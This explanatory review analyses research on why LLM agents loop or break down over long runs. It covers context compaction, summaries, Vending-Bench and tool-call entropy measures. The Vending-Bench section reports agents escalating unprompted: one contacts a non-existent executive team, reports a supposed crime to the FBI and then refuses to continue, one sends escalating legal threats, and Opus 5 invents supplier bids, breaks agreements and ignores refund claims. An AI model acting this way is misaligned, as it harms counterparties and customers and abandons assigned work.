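*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how compaction affects loops. It counts a step as a loop if the agent repeats a tool call from any earlier step, with the same arguments and exactly the same result. A single repeat is enough to classify a run as looping, so many of these runs are far milder than sixty identical searches. Looping runs by the main agent, Qwen3-8B with compaction, contained 6.5 repeats on average.

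The agent worked on 300 tasks from CodeGym, which turns programming problems into series of tool calls. In a similar training task, it had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool to find the next unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. It searched from the same position three times and got the same server each time, because it hadn't marked it as visited.

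When the history passed a set length, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and replaced everything in between with a summary. Qwen3-8B wrote the summary itself and was told to keep exact values, results and the actions it had taken.

| Context | Runs with a loop (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0 | 31.7 |
| Summary above 8,192 tokens | 51.0 | No figure |
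| Summary above 4,096 tokens | 57.3 | 25.1 |
| Summary above 2,048 tokens | 64.7 | 20.0 |
| Cut at 4,096 tokens, no summary | 65.3 | 18.0 |

Loops were rarest with the longest context and became more common each time the context limit fell, which is the opposite of what we would expect if longer contexts caused loops.

Runs with a 4,096-token limit were longer than runs with full history (15.0 steps compared with 12.2), which gave them more chances to loop, but the risk at each step was also higher. Between the 6th and 10th steps, 22.3% of the compacting agent's actions were repeats, compared with 6.8% with full history. Between the 16th and 20th steps, the figures were 42.8% and 13.9%.

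The compacting agent's risk therefore rose steeply even though its harness kept shortening the context, so a growing context can't easily explain the rise. More likely, the agent had more past actions to repeat, and the longer runs were more often on hard tasks.

All of these contexts are very short for a working agent. A limit of 4,096 tokens is about 3,000 words, and the example agent would pass it on its second step. Even a full-history run averaged about 24,000 tokens, within Qwen3-8B's trained length of 32,768. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent with 100,000 tokens of history would loop more or less after compaction.

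The size of the effect varies between models. The Gemini rows cover only tasks long enough to trigger a summary.

| Model | Summary limit (tokens) | Runs with a loop, full history (%) | Runs with a loop, summarised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4,096 | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 26.0 | 38.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1,400 | 40.8 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 1,400 | 46.5 | 65.5 |
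| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,400 | 33.1 | 61.9 |

On the same tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose by a factor of 1.9 when its history was summarised. Chen and colleagues also give a larger factor of 2.9, but that compares the long tasks that triggered a summary with all full-history runs, including short ones in which the model had little chance to loop. Llama's loop rate hardly changed, possibly because it made little use of its full history.

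### What the missing record does

Chen and colleagues tested whether lost information causes the extra loops. They took 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs, all after a compaction, and prepared two versions of the context at each, one with the last completed call and its result and one without. They then sampled the agent's next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it.

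An agent can repeat a call without malfunctioning. If a situation led it to make the call once, the same situation with no record of the call will often lead it to do so again.

A second test compared contexts of about the same length at 150 points where the agent had looped. The agent repeated the looping action 15.3% of the time with the full record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the action and its result, and 43.3% with neither. Since length was matched, the difference must come from the information in the context, and one accurate line was nearly as useful as the full record.

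A summary's note about a call has to include the result. In another test, a note recording only that the agent had proposed a call but not run it left the repetition rate at about 74%, the same as before the call had come up. Adding the result to the note lowered the rate to 29%. A summary that lists an agent's plans without their results may do little to prevent loops.

These tests also limit how much copying can explain. If any earlier call made the same call more likely, deleting the record should have reduced repetition, but repetition increased greatly. Copying may still cause loops when the history contains many identical calls, because the model may continue the pattern rather than treat the earlier results as evidence that the work is done. The tests mostly compare one record with none, so they don't rule this out.

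The record may also have less effect as it gets older. The agent repeated a call 4.9% of the time right after making it, but 16.5% of the time later in the run, with the record still present. Attention dilution would predict this increase, but the researchers chose the later points because the agent had looped there, so the second figure is probably higher than it would be at an average point.

### Why keeping the record isn't enough

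Even with nothing deleted, 29.0% of Qwen3-8B's runs contained a loop. A small risk at each step can produce a rate like that. If an agent had an independent 3.3% chance of a repeat at each of the 11 steps after its first, about 31% of its runs would contain at least one repeat.

With summaries at 4,096 tokens, 25.2% of runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context. In another 32.1%, the agent repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. The 25.2% is close to the full-history rate, so Chen and colleagues conclude that compaction mainly adds loops in which the agent repeats only summarised calls.

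The two kinds of loop are harder to separate than they seem. If an agent repeats a search because the summary left it out, the repeat is now in the context. If the agent then makes the same search a third time, the whole run counts towards the 25.2%, so some of those loops may also have started because a record was lost.

Listing past actions in the summary did not clearly reduce looping. The agent looped in 57.3% of runs with the ordinary summary, 52.0% with a trace of every executed call, and 62.7% with a ledger of the actions it had tried. The researchers tested each alternative once on the 300 tasks, so differences of about five points could be chance. Retrieval memory, which stores old history outside the context and brings parts of it back, lowered the rate to 42.7%, still well above the full-history rate.

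A ledger helps very little, which is puzzling because a single line worked so well in the controlled test. Chen and colleagues argue that agents often fail to use records they have. The ledgers may also have been worse than the line in the test, which was a correct statement about exactly the action in question. A ledger from a real run can contain mistakes or bury the relevant entry among many others.

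A harness can also block a repeated call and return the earlier result with a warning. With this blocker, Qwen3-8B still proposed calls it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without it. The share of tasks is a slightly unfair measure, because the blocker can't act until the first repeat. But the number of such proposals per task fell only from 5.3 to 4.8.

The warning and the old result had just been added to the end of the context, so neither lost memory nor dilution can explain this persistence. Always picking the most probable token doesn't account for the loops either, since the loop rate was 63.3% with some randomness in the selection.

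Training worked much better. DeLoop pairs each looping action with the first later action that broke the loop, and trains the model to prefer the later action in the same situation. After Qwen3-8B was trained on 8,000 such pairs from its own runs, the share of runs that looped fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, with the same 4,096-token limit. Much of the looping therefore depended on how the model responded to a short history. Some of the drop came from shorter runs, since the average fell from 15.0 steps to 4.7, but the risk of looping was lower at every stage of a run.

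Removing the loops raised the share of tasks Qwen3-8B solved only slightly, from 25.1% to 25.9%. Before training, 85% of its looping runs had failed, compared with 68% of its other runs, but hard tasks probably caused both the loops and many of the failures. Loops may have lowered the larger models' success rates more, since Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B each solved about 7 percentage points more tasks after the same kind of training.

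### When the summary fails

Compaction can also fail without stopping the run. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a command-line terminal. During one training campaign, the requested summary length didn't fit the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness used a short fragment of the history instead. Agents repeated finished work, their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more of them ran out of time.

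The higher turn count is weak evidence by itself. In the main training run, average turns rose from about 10 to 21 while the model's scores improved, presumably because it had learned to work for longer. Yang and colleagues make the same point. They don't describe a comparison run with working summaries or say how much work the agents repeated. Still, their account matches the deletion experiment, in which agents redid work when they had no record of it.

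Loops caused by a failed summary could easily be mistaken for context rot. The agent works normally until the context reaches the compaction limit, then starts repeating itself. An engineer would see the loops begin at about the same token count in every run, as they would if the context were too long, although the summary had actually left the agent with too little text.

### Where shortening helps

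Shortening the history works much better on BrowseComp, a set of web research questions that can take hundreds of searches to answer. Li and colleagues tested three open models on 150 of the questions. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSwing*, tested three other models on 200 questions, with a 128,000-token window and up to 400 turns.

The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. The first three rows come from the SelfCompact study and the rest from the AgentSwing study. In the last column, the method chooses when or how to shorten the history.

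| Model | Full history | Summary | Recent steps only | Discard-all | SelfCompact or AgentSwing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30.1 | 35.4 | 33.5 | 31.6 | 41.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.2 | 55.3 | 54.5 | 52.7 | 59.3 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 42.7 | 51.6 | 49.8 | 45.5 | 57.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 | 48.0 | 52.5 | 50.5 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.5 | 48.5 | 52.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Tongyi-DR-30B | 48.0 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 60.5 |

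Every method did better than keeping the full history, with every model. SelfCompact also cost less than keeping the full history. With MiniMax-M2.5, it cut the average cost per question from 19 cents to 9.

Giving the model conditions for when to compact makes a large difference. Without them, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 33.6%, slightly worse than with summaries at a fixed limit. Models apparently can't detect very well when their own context has become a problem.

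AgentSwing prepares three contexts each time the history reaches the limit: a summary, the five most recent steps, and a fresh start. It continues the run from each for three turns, then has the model pick the most promising one. Choosing at random instead lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 60.0% to 51.0%.

The gains don't come only from removing harmful text. An agent that keeps its full history has to stop when the window is full, and if it hasn't answered by then, it fails the question. Shortening gives it room to continue. Feng and colleagues therefore split the success rate into two parts:

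success rate = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are correct.

They varied the context length at which discard-all took effect, allowed 400 turns throughout, and compared accuracy on questions that the agent had answered at every setting. Both models they tested answered correctly less often when that length was greater. This is better evidence of context rot in working agents, because extra room to continue can't explain the difference. But it concerns wrong answers, and neither BrowseComp study counted loops.

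Fresh starts also need plenty of turns. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of reaching an answer, five attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one. But the attempts aren't independent if the agent keeps repeating the same failed approach. When Feng and colleagues allowed only a few turns, shortening the history helped little, and some methods did worse than keeping all of it.

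Results on the hardest questions show the drawback of a fresh start. On 45 questions, every method had to shorten Tongyi-DR-30B's history.

| Method | Answered | Correct | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard-all | 11 | 9 | 341 |
| Summary | 35 | 9 | 216 |
| Five most recent steps | 42 | 9 | 153 |

Discard-all had the highest share of correct answers, 9 out of 11, but it solved no more questions than the other two. The agent gave fewer wrong answers mainly because it gave fewer answers, and it used more than twice as many turns as it did when it kept the five most recent steps. Some of those turns may have repeated earlier searches. Under DeLoop's definition, rerunning an old search and getting the same result is a loop, even if it is part of a second attempt that succeeds.

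An example from Li and colleagues shows how much depends on what a summary keeps. An agent had to identify a mushroom and had already checked four facts that led to the answer, "Medusa mushroom". A summary made at a fixed limit left those facts out, and the agent guessed "Morel mushroom". When it kept its full history instead, the agent used up its budget on unproductive reasoning and gave no answer.

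In the other example, from the AgentSwing study, a summary kept too much. An agent searching for a musician had followed several wrong leads before finding a useful clue. The summary kept the main wrong lead, while a fresh start returned the agent to a broad search. Only the version with the most recent steps kept the useful clue without the older mistakes, which led the agent to the answer.

Li and colleagues counted how often a model's answer to a mathematics problem changed between right and wrong after a summary. With one small Qwen model, 1,486 answers went from wrong to right and 1,009 from right to wrong. Summaries helped overall, but about 40% of the changes in correctness were for the worse.

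### When the model believes its window is nearly full

An agent might also behave differently when it estimates that it has little context left, based on a token count from the harness or the model's own guess. It might skip its tests, rush to an answer or declare the task finished. This would look like context rot because it would happen late in the run and at high token counts, but the cause would be the estimate rather than the text in the context.

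Researchers could test whether agents hurry because they believe they are running out of space by giving two agents the same 100,000-token history, and telling one that its window holds 110,000 tokens and the other that it holds a million. If the first agent hurried and the second didn't, the length of the text couldn't be the reason. In that case, a fresh start with a reset token count should stop the hurrying, but a summary might not, especially if it mentioned that space was running out.

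### Removing the pattern but keeping the result

Whether shortening the history prevents loops depends on how much the agent needs the deleted text. On CodeGym, the agent needs a record of what it has checked and changed, and the histories were short to begin with, so deleting part of them removed mostly useful information. On BrowseComp, a long history contains many abandoned leads, and if a search result is deleted, the agent can repeat the search in a few turns.

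An agent can learn from twenty identical failed searches in its history that the search doesn't work, but the record also gives it a pattern to copy. In the maze experiment by Wan and colleagues, an agent that had started by going back and forth did far better when its harness periodically cut the history to a single step. But if a harness deletes all twenty searches, the agent may start the same searches again. A summary that describes an abandoned search as unfinished could have the same effect.

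A better replacement would be a single line stating that the agent ran this search twenty times and found nothing. Researchers could test this on agents that are already looping by comparing the full record, the single line, and no record, adding unrelated text to keep the lengths equal. If copying sustains the loop and missing information restarts it, the single line should produce the fewest repeats. If length is the main cause, all three should produce about the same number.

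## When in a run breakdowns begin

Two studies report when breakdowns begin in ordinary runs, one in simulated days and the other in steps, so their results can be compared with the growth of the context.

### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents run a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders products by email. A second agent, standing in for a human worker, fills the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates daily sales from prices, weather and the day of the week. Each tool call moves the clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

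A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson, of the AI safety company Andon Labs, tested nine models and planned five runs for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final net worth, $2,218, but sold nothing in its worst run. One human volunteer, given five hours, finished with $844.

The harness sends the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. To make up for the lost text, the agent can store notes in a scratchpad, a table of named entries, and a searchable database. A typical run used about 25 million tokens, summed over all calls to the model. If half of the run's 2,000 messages come from the model, it makes 1,000 calls averaging 25,000 tokens each.

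The models had windows of 100,000 to 2 million tokens, so no agent came close to filling its window. Contexts this short also rule out most problems caused by token distances longer than those in training.

### One misread delivery date

Most of the breakdowns began when an agent wrongly assumed that an order had arrived. After placing an order, the agent gets an email with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it tells the second agent to put the products in the machine. If the delivery comes later that day, the second agent reports an error. Waiting a few hours would solve the problem, but many agents concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

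In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the business. By message 190 it was searching for emergency contacts, and three messages later it wrote to an "executive team" that didn't exist. At message 245 it announced that the business was closing. When the $2 fee continued, it reported a financial crime to the FBI (message 359). It then refused to go on, and its last message, number 1,076, was empty.

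Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the products arrived, and decided that the supplier had taken its money. It emailed him every day. It first threatened legal action if he did not respond within 30 days, and by day 77 it had cut the deadline to one second. It later planned a "total nuclear legal intervention".

OpenAI's o3-mini also mistook products in transit for delivered ones. Later in the same run it began writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which the harness couldn't carry out. It wrote that it was advancing to the next day, the harness prompted it to use its tools, and it wrote the same thing again. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

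One kind of mistake led two models to escalate and a third to get stuck in a loop of malformed calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same kind of mistake and gave up, writing that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. The type of breakdown seems to depend more on the model than on the trigger.

Backlund and Petersson describe the traces of failed runs in detail, but they don't count how often an agent misread a date and recovered. Some agents did recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed, and it was still asking for something to do hundreds of messages later. Then it reread an old delivery email, noticed that the date was later than its attempt to fill the machine, and started selling again. It recovered by correcting its mistake with information it had already seen, without the harness giving it a fresh start or a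 shorter context.

The o3-mini and Haiku runs also look like copying from the agent's own history. The 30,000-token cap may have made Haiku's escalation worse. As new emails came in, the oldest and mildest ones dropped out of the context, leaving the model with increasingly extreme examples to continue from. This explanation would fit the traces, but the study doesn't test it.

Some loops began without a failure. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini didn't sell more and seemed to get stuck skipping from one day to the next without trying to make sales.

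### Sales and full memory

The researchers tested whether long contexts caused the breakdowns by comparing the day each model stopped selling with the day its history reached 30,000 tokens, when the context stopped growing. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Sales stop (day) | Memory full (day) | Difference (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
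| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |

Backlund and Petersson conclude that models generally stagnate well after their memory is full. This is true of the first four models in the table. In three Gemini models, memory filled and sales stopped less than a week apart. In the remaining two models, sales stopped before memory was full.

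They also report a near-zero correlation of 0.167 between the two dates and take it as evidence that growing input length can't be the whole explanation. But the figure is this low almost entirely because of Gemini 2.0 Pro. The correlation for the other eight pairs of dates is about 0.81.

The Gemini 2.0 Pro figures also call for caution because they probably come from a single run. The paper gives $273.70 as both the model's average and lowest net worth, and 118 items as both its average and lowest sales. Five separate runs are unlikely to have all ended with the same net worth to the cent. If the figures do come from a single run, that run accounts for the difference between almost no correlation and a strong one.

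The higher figure doesn't show that full memory causes breakdowns, though. The day an agent's memory fills and the day it breaks down both depend on how many messages it uses per simulated day. Suppose that every agent fills its memory at message 400 and breaks down at message 1,000, for unrelated reasons. An agent that sends 10 messages a day would reach these points on days 40 and 100, and one that sends 20 would reach them on days 20 and 50. Across agents with different message rates, the two dates would be perfectly correlated even though full memory didn't cause the breakdowns.

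Real runs differed even more than this. The longest o3-mini run covered 222 simulated days, or about nine messages a day if it used all 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run used 1,076 messages in about 18 days, or roughly 60 a day, partly because the clock doesn't advance when an agent only writes text.

A breakdown can also change when memory fills. An agent that has stopped selling and only skips ahead each morning adds very little text per day, so it may take months to reach 30,000 tokens. This could be why Gemini 2.0 Pro's memory filled so late. If so, the early breakdown delayed the filling of memory, which is the reverse of the effect the researchers were looking for.

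Averages also obscure differences between runs. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without any sales and the fifth went well, so its average of 15 days probably doesn't match any of them. If a run was still selling at message 2,000, the day recorded as the end of its sales is just the day the run ended.

With so few models, neither correlation is precise. Their standard 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, running from about −0.56 to 0.75 for the published figure and from about 0.25 to 0.96 for the recalculated one.

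The researchers also argue that if length were the cause, performance should get worse while the context is growing, and Sonnet lasted another 51 days after the context had stopped growing. But the context remained full during those days, so its length could still have caused the breakdown. If the risk of a breakdown rises with length and then stays at 2% a day, the average wait from that point is 50 days. A constant risk per step would produce the same delay, so a late breakdown doesn't show whether the cause is context length or the number of steps.

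The dates make it unlikely that every breakdown needs a very long context. At least two models typically stopped selling before they had 30,000 tokens of history, although Haiku had hardly started selling. Length could still contribute to these breakdowns, since accuracy can fall on inputs of that size too.

### More memory, worse results

In a separate experiment, Backlund and Petersson varied context length directly by running GPT-4o mini with memory caps of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, five times each. The agents with more memory did worse. Agents used their note-taking tools about equally often at all three sizes, so those with less memory didn't make up for it by taking more notes.

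This result supports the length account more strongly than the correlation does, because the researchers set the cap. But the samples are small and the outcomes vary widely. With the 30,000-token cap, two of the five runs ended with a profit and most of the others failed early. If each run had a 40% chance of success regardless of the cap, a set of five would produce at most one success about a third of the time and three or more about as often. One lucky or unlucky run could therefore change the order of the three settings.

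The agents with 10,000 tokens also got worse over time. A smaller context may have helped GPT-4o mini, but it didn't prevent the decline.

### Newer models run the business for a year

The models in the original study date from 2024 and early 2025. Andon Labs has since released Vending-Bench 2, in which each agent runs the machine for a simulated year. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, delayed and failed deliveries, and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

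Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, from a starting balance of $500, and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500. The later Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

The highest recent figure is a record average balance of $11,182, which Claude Opus 5 reached in a version where agents compete, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) lists its rivals as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The competition makes the figure hard to compare with the earlier scores.

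Opus 5 earned the money partly by inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with the other agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. This behaviour is bad but coherent, so it doesn't count as a breakdown.

These scores suggest that late deliveries no longer make the best models break down as easily, since the benchmark now deliberately includes delays and failures and the models still make a profit. Shorter contexts probably don't explain the improvement. According to a third-party summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the harness now keeps 69,000 tokens and runs last 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If that is right, the newer agents take more steps, with more text in context, than the earlier ones that wrote to the FBI.

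However, the averages don't show that breakdowns have stopped, because four runs that end with $10,000 and one that ends with nothing also average $8,000. Opus 4.8's drop doesn't mean that it fell into loops either, since poor prices or bad bargaining can also lower a score.

### Dating a breakdown by its tool calls

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, propose a measure that should work for any agent with several tools, whereas sales figures only work for agents that sell something. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks fall into four groups by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. The researchers ran each task three times with an ordinary harness and three times with one that added a notepad, and completed 23,392 runs.

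They call a breakdown a meltdown, and their examples include contradicting earlier observations and inventing tool results. To find the first step of a meltdown, they look at which tools the agent used in its last five calls and calculate the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of those calls that used tool *i*. This is the same kind of quantity as attention entropy, but it measures how evenly the agent spreads its calls over its tools. The meltdown begins at the first step where *H* is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five steps earlier.

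The table shows how often the measure detected a meltdown with the ordinary harness, and the median step at which it began. A dash means there were too few cases to give a median.

| Time a person would need | DeepSeek V3 | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-4.5 Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | 4%, step 11 | 4%, step 13 | 0%, – | 1%, – |
| 5–30 minutes | 10%, step 14 | 7%, step 16 | 2%, step 16 | 4%, step 20 |
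| 30–120 minutes | 5%, step 18 | 4%, step 16 | 2%, step 11 | 2%, step 34 |
| Over 2 hours | 19%, step 17 | 13%, step 24 | 4%, step 15 | 0%, – |

For the two models with the most detected meltdowns, the median onset lies between steps 11 and 24. The other six models had meltdown rates of 0% to 2%.

### What the threshold detects

Only a few mixtures of tools are possible in five calls, so it's easy to check which ones exceed the threshold.

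| Tools in the last five calls | Entropy (bits) | Above 1.711? |
|---|---|---|
| One tool five times | 0 | No |
| One four times, another once | 0.72 | No |
| One three times, another twice | 0.97 | No |
| One three times, two others once each | 1.37 | No |
| Two twice each, a third once | 1.52 | No |
| One twice, three others once each | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

An agent therefore has to use at least four different tools in five calls. The measure does not detect simple loops at all, because sixty identical searches score zero and alternating between the same two tools scores at most 0.97.

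The measure can also flag good work. Suppose a coding agent starts by reading five files, so the entropy of its calls is zero. It then runs the tests, edits a file, lists a directory, reads another file and runs the tests again. These last five calls have an entropy of 1.92 bits, so the measure marks step 10 as the start of a meltdown, although the agent has done nothing odd.

This may explain what Khanal and colleagues call a paradox. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the highest meltdown rates on the longest tasks but also completed the largest share of the work. Llama 3.1 8B, which fully solved only about 5% of the tasks that take people more than half an hour, had no detected meltdowns on them. The researchers suggest that strong models try ambitious strategies that sometimes break down, for example by calling one tool repeatedly with small changes to its inputs, but such repetition lowers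 the entropy. A simpler explanation is that strong models use a wider range of tools, which the measure counts as disorder.

The paper gives two accounts of how the threshold was set. One passage says the researchers chose it to match runs they had labelled by hand as meltdowns, and a later one says it came from 1,590 runs on short tasks. If the second account is right, the threshold marks tool use that is unusual for a short task but may be normal for a long one.

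The harness stopped a run when the agent made the same call with the same inputs three times within six steps, so it would have hidden most plain loops. Counting the stopped runs by step would show when loops begin more directly than entropy does.

### Early steps and short contexts

The onset steps are less informative about timing than they seem. Two full five-call windows can't be compared before step 10, so a breakdown at step 4 can't be recorded at that step. The lowest median in the study is 10, for Llama 3.1 8B on the shortest tasks. An onset also can't come after the last step of a run, so longer tasks allow later onsets. This could account for much of the rise in DeepSeek V3's median from 11 to 17 or 18.

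Khanal and colleagues write that meltdowns are particularly common when the context window fills up, but their runs were probably far too short to fill it. The harness gave each run an input budget of 120,000 tokens. If this budget covers the total input across all steps, an agent that reached step 24 had an average context of at most 5,000 tokens. If it instead limits a single context, the context could have been much longer.

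The study's low cost suggests that contexts were short. A run cost about half a cent on average, which would buy about 36,000 tokens at DeepSeek V3's price of 14 cents per million input tokens, even if the output were free. Runs on the longest tasks would have used more tokens than average, and prices differ between models, but few agents can have been close to filling their context windows at step 17.

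Scores on the longest tasks also depended on the type of work. In software engineering, the average share of work completed fell from 90% on the shortest tasks to 44% on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 74% to 71%. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The time a person would need is therefore a poor guide to the length of an agent's run. Extra calls add both steps and text, so either could explain the difference between the two types of work.

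The share of failed runs that ended before the agent had completed a single subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. The researchers take this as a sign that one error makes the next more likely, but it may instead be that harder tasks have harder first subtasks. These failures also may not have come early in the run, since an agent can spend dozens of steps on its first subtask.

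The notepad harness added the agent's saved notes to the context at every step. On tasks over half an hour, it didn't clearly improve any model's score, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's share of completed work from 85% to 71%. The added text may have hurt performance, which would fit the length account. But writing notes also used up steps, and a wrong note would have stayed in the context for the rest of the run.

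### Coding agents that reread their files

Repetition can also build up without a clear starting point. *LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu et al., 2025) tested six commercial models on 8,000 programming scenarios, with up to 50 conversation turns each. In the logs, after about 12 turns, agents increasingly reread files and repeated failed tool calls with minimal changes. The paper gives no counts of either, so readers can't tell how quickly the repetition grew.

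Qiu and colleagues report that models averaging fewer than 12 turns stay above 0.62 on their efficiency score, and that scores fall at an accelerating rate in longer conversations. The 12-turn figure mostly reflects differences between models, and the most efficient of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 12.3 turns. The score rates how fast and memory-efficient the agent's code is likely to be and whether the agent read the relevant files before changing anything, but it doesn't count repeated calls.

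The projects ranged from about 10,000 tokens to a million, but size made almost no difference to how well agents understood the code. GPT-4.1's comprehension score was 0.711 on the smallest projects and 0.706 on the largest, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.711 to 0.730. Average conversation length barely changed either.

An agent working on a million-token project may have had no more text in its context than one working on a much smaller project, so we can't conclude that a million tokens of context does no harm. In most scenarios the agent started with only a description of the project and a list of its files, and opened files as needed. The harness also compressed the context when it reached 40%, 60% and 95% of the model's limit.

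*Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of research on agent failures (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), cites the study as evidence that performance declines faster and faster as conversations get longer. It doesn't mention that scores stayed flat across project sizes. The review describes a decline over turns, and Qiu and colleagues didn't measure how that decline relates to the number of tokens in the context.

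The harness may have caused some of the rereading. Once the context reached 40% of the limit, the harness replaced files that the agent hadn't opened for five turns with outlines, which kept function names but removed the code inside the functions. An agent that needed the code again had to reopen the file. This resembles the DeLoop experiments, in which agents repeated calls because the harness had removed the results.

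The simulated user also encouraged more exploration. In one published conversation, it told the agent to "continue exploring other relevant files" after the agent had listed the project's contents. In a project of 11 files, an agent that keeps following such instructions will soon run out of new files to read.

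## Separating length from steps and from failures

Researchers can test all three explanations at once by modelling the risk of a breakdown at each step. Suppose an agent is still working normally when it reaches step *s*, and let *h* be the chance that it breaks down at that step. A simple model is

ln(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *a* + β₁*L* + β₂*s* + β₃*F*,

where *L* is the length of the context in thousands of tokens and *F* is the number of failures so far. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a breakdown. Each β is the change in this logarithm when one quantity rises by one unit and the other two stay the same. If β₃ were 0.18, for example, each further failure would multiply the odds by about 1.2.

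The length account predicts that β₁ is above zero, and the failures account predicts that β₃ is. In the simple version of the steps account, every step carries the same risk and long runs break down more often only because they have more steps, so all three numbers are zero. In a stronger version, β₂ is above zero, so step 80 is riskier than step 5 even with the same amount of text and the same number of failures.

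### Why ordinary runs can't settle it

In the 84-step example run, each step adds 1,500 tokens and one step in six fails, so *L* = 2 + 1.5*s* and *F* is about *s*/6. Putting these into the model leaves

ln(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = (*a* + 2β₁) + (1.5β₁ + β₂ + β₃/6)*s*.

The data can determine only the total in the second bracket. If that total is 0.03, it could come entirely from length (β₁ = 0.02), steps (β₂ = 0.03) or failures (β₃ = 0.18). All three explanations predict the same odds of a breakdown at every step, rising about twelvefold over the run, so no number of additional runs like this one could show which explanation is right.

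Real runs are less regular, which helps a little. But if the step number accounts for 99% of the variation in context length, the margin of error on β₁ is ten times what it would be if the two were unrelated. A researcher would need 100 times as many runs to get the same precision. The model also assumes that risk rises in a straight line on the log-odds scale. If the true effect of steps is curved, the regression may show a false effect of length.

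Hard tasks also produce long runs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports this for all 19 coding agents it covers, so it compares successful and failed runs on the same task. In one example, two agents each took 32 steps on the same software problem. One explored the code first, wrote several patches that failed and finally passed a test. The other wrote a patch on its first step and kept patching and testing without recovering.

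Failure can lengthen the context, too. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that one Qwen model averaged 64,700 tokens of context in failed runs and 45,600 in successful ones on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Failed runs may have used more context because an agent that hasn't found the answer keeps looking. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, one Gemma model did the opposite, averaging 72,300 tokens in failed runs and 82,200 in successful ones.

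Holding failures fixed can even hide a real effect of length. If long contexts made an agent mistype commands, and the failed commands then pushed it into a loop, length would make no difference among runs with the same number of failures. β₁ would be zero even though the long contexts caused the loops. To measure the total effect of length, researchers have to set the length themselves.

Agents' own explanations are a poor substitute for such experiments. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses survival analysis, which includes the model above, and also sorts the reasons agents give when they fail. Fatigue or depletion makes up 10.6% of these reasons overall and 19.7% in the last few steps. The reasons also changed greatly with the age of the character the agent was playing, so the agents were probably writing whatever suited the role rather than reporting real fatigue.

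### The same steps with a shorter context

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) shortened the context while keeping the number of steps the same. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models. In three of its four tasks, the model gets a series of 2 to 32 operations and has to update account balances, track a variable's value, or edit a short string. The table shows the three versions of each series and how much the log-odds of success changed when the number of operations doubled.

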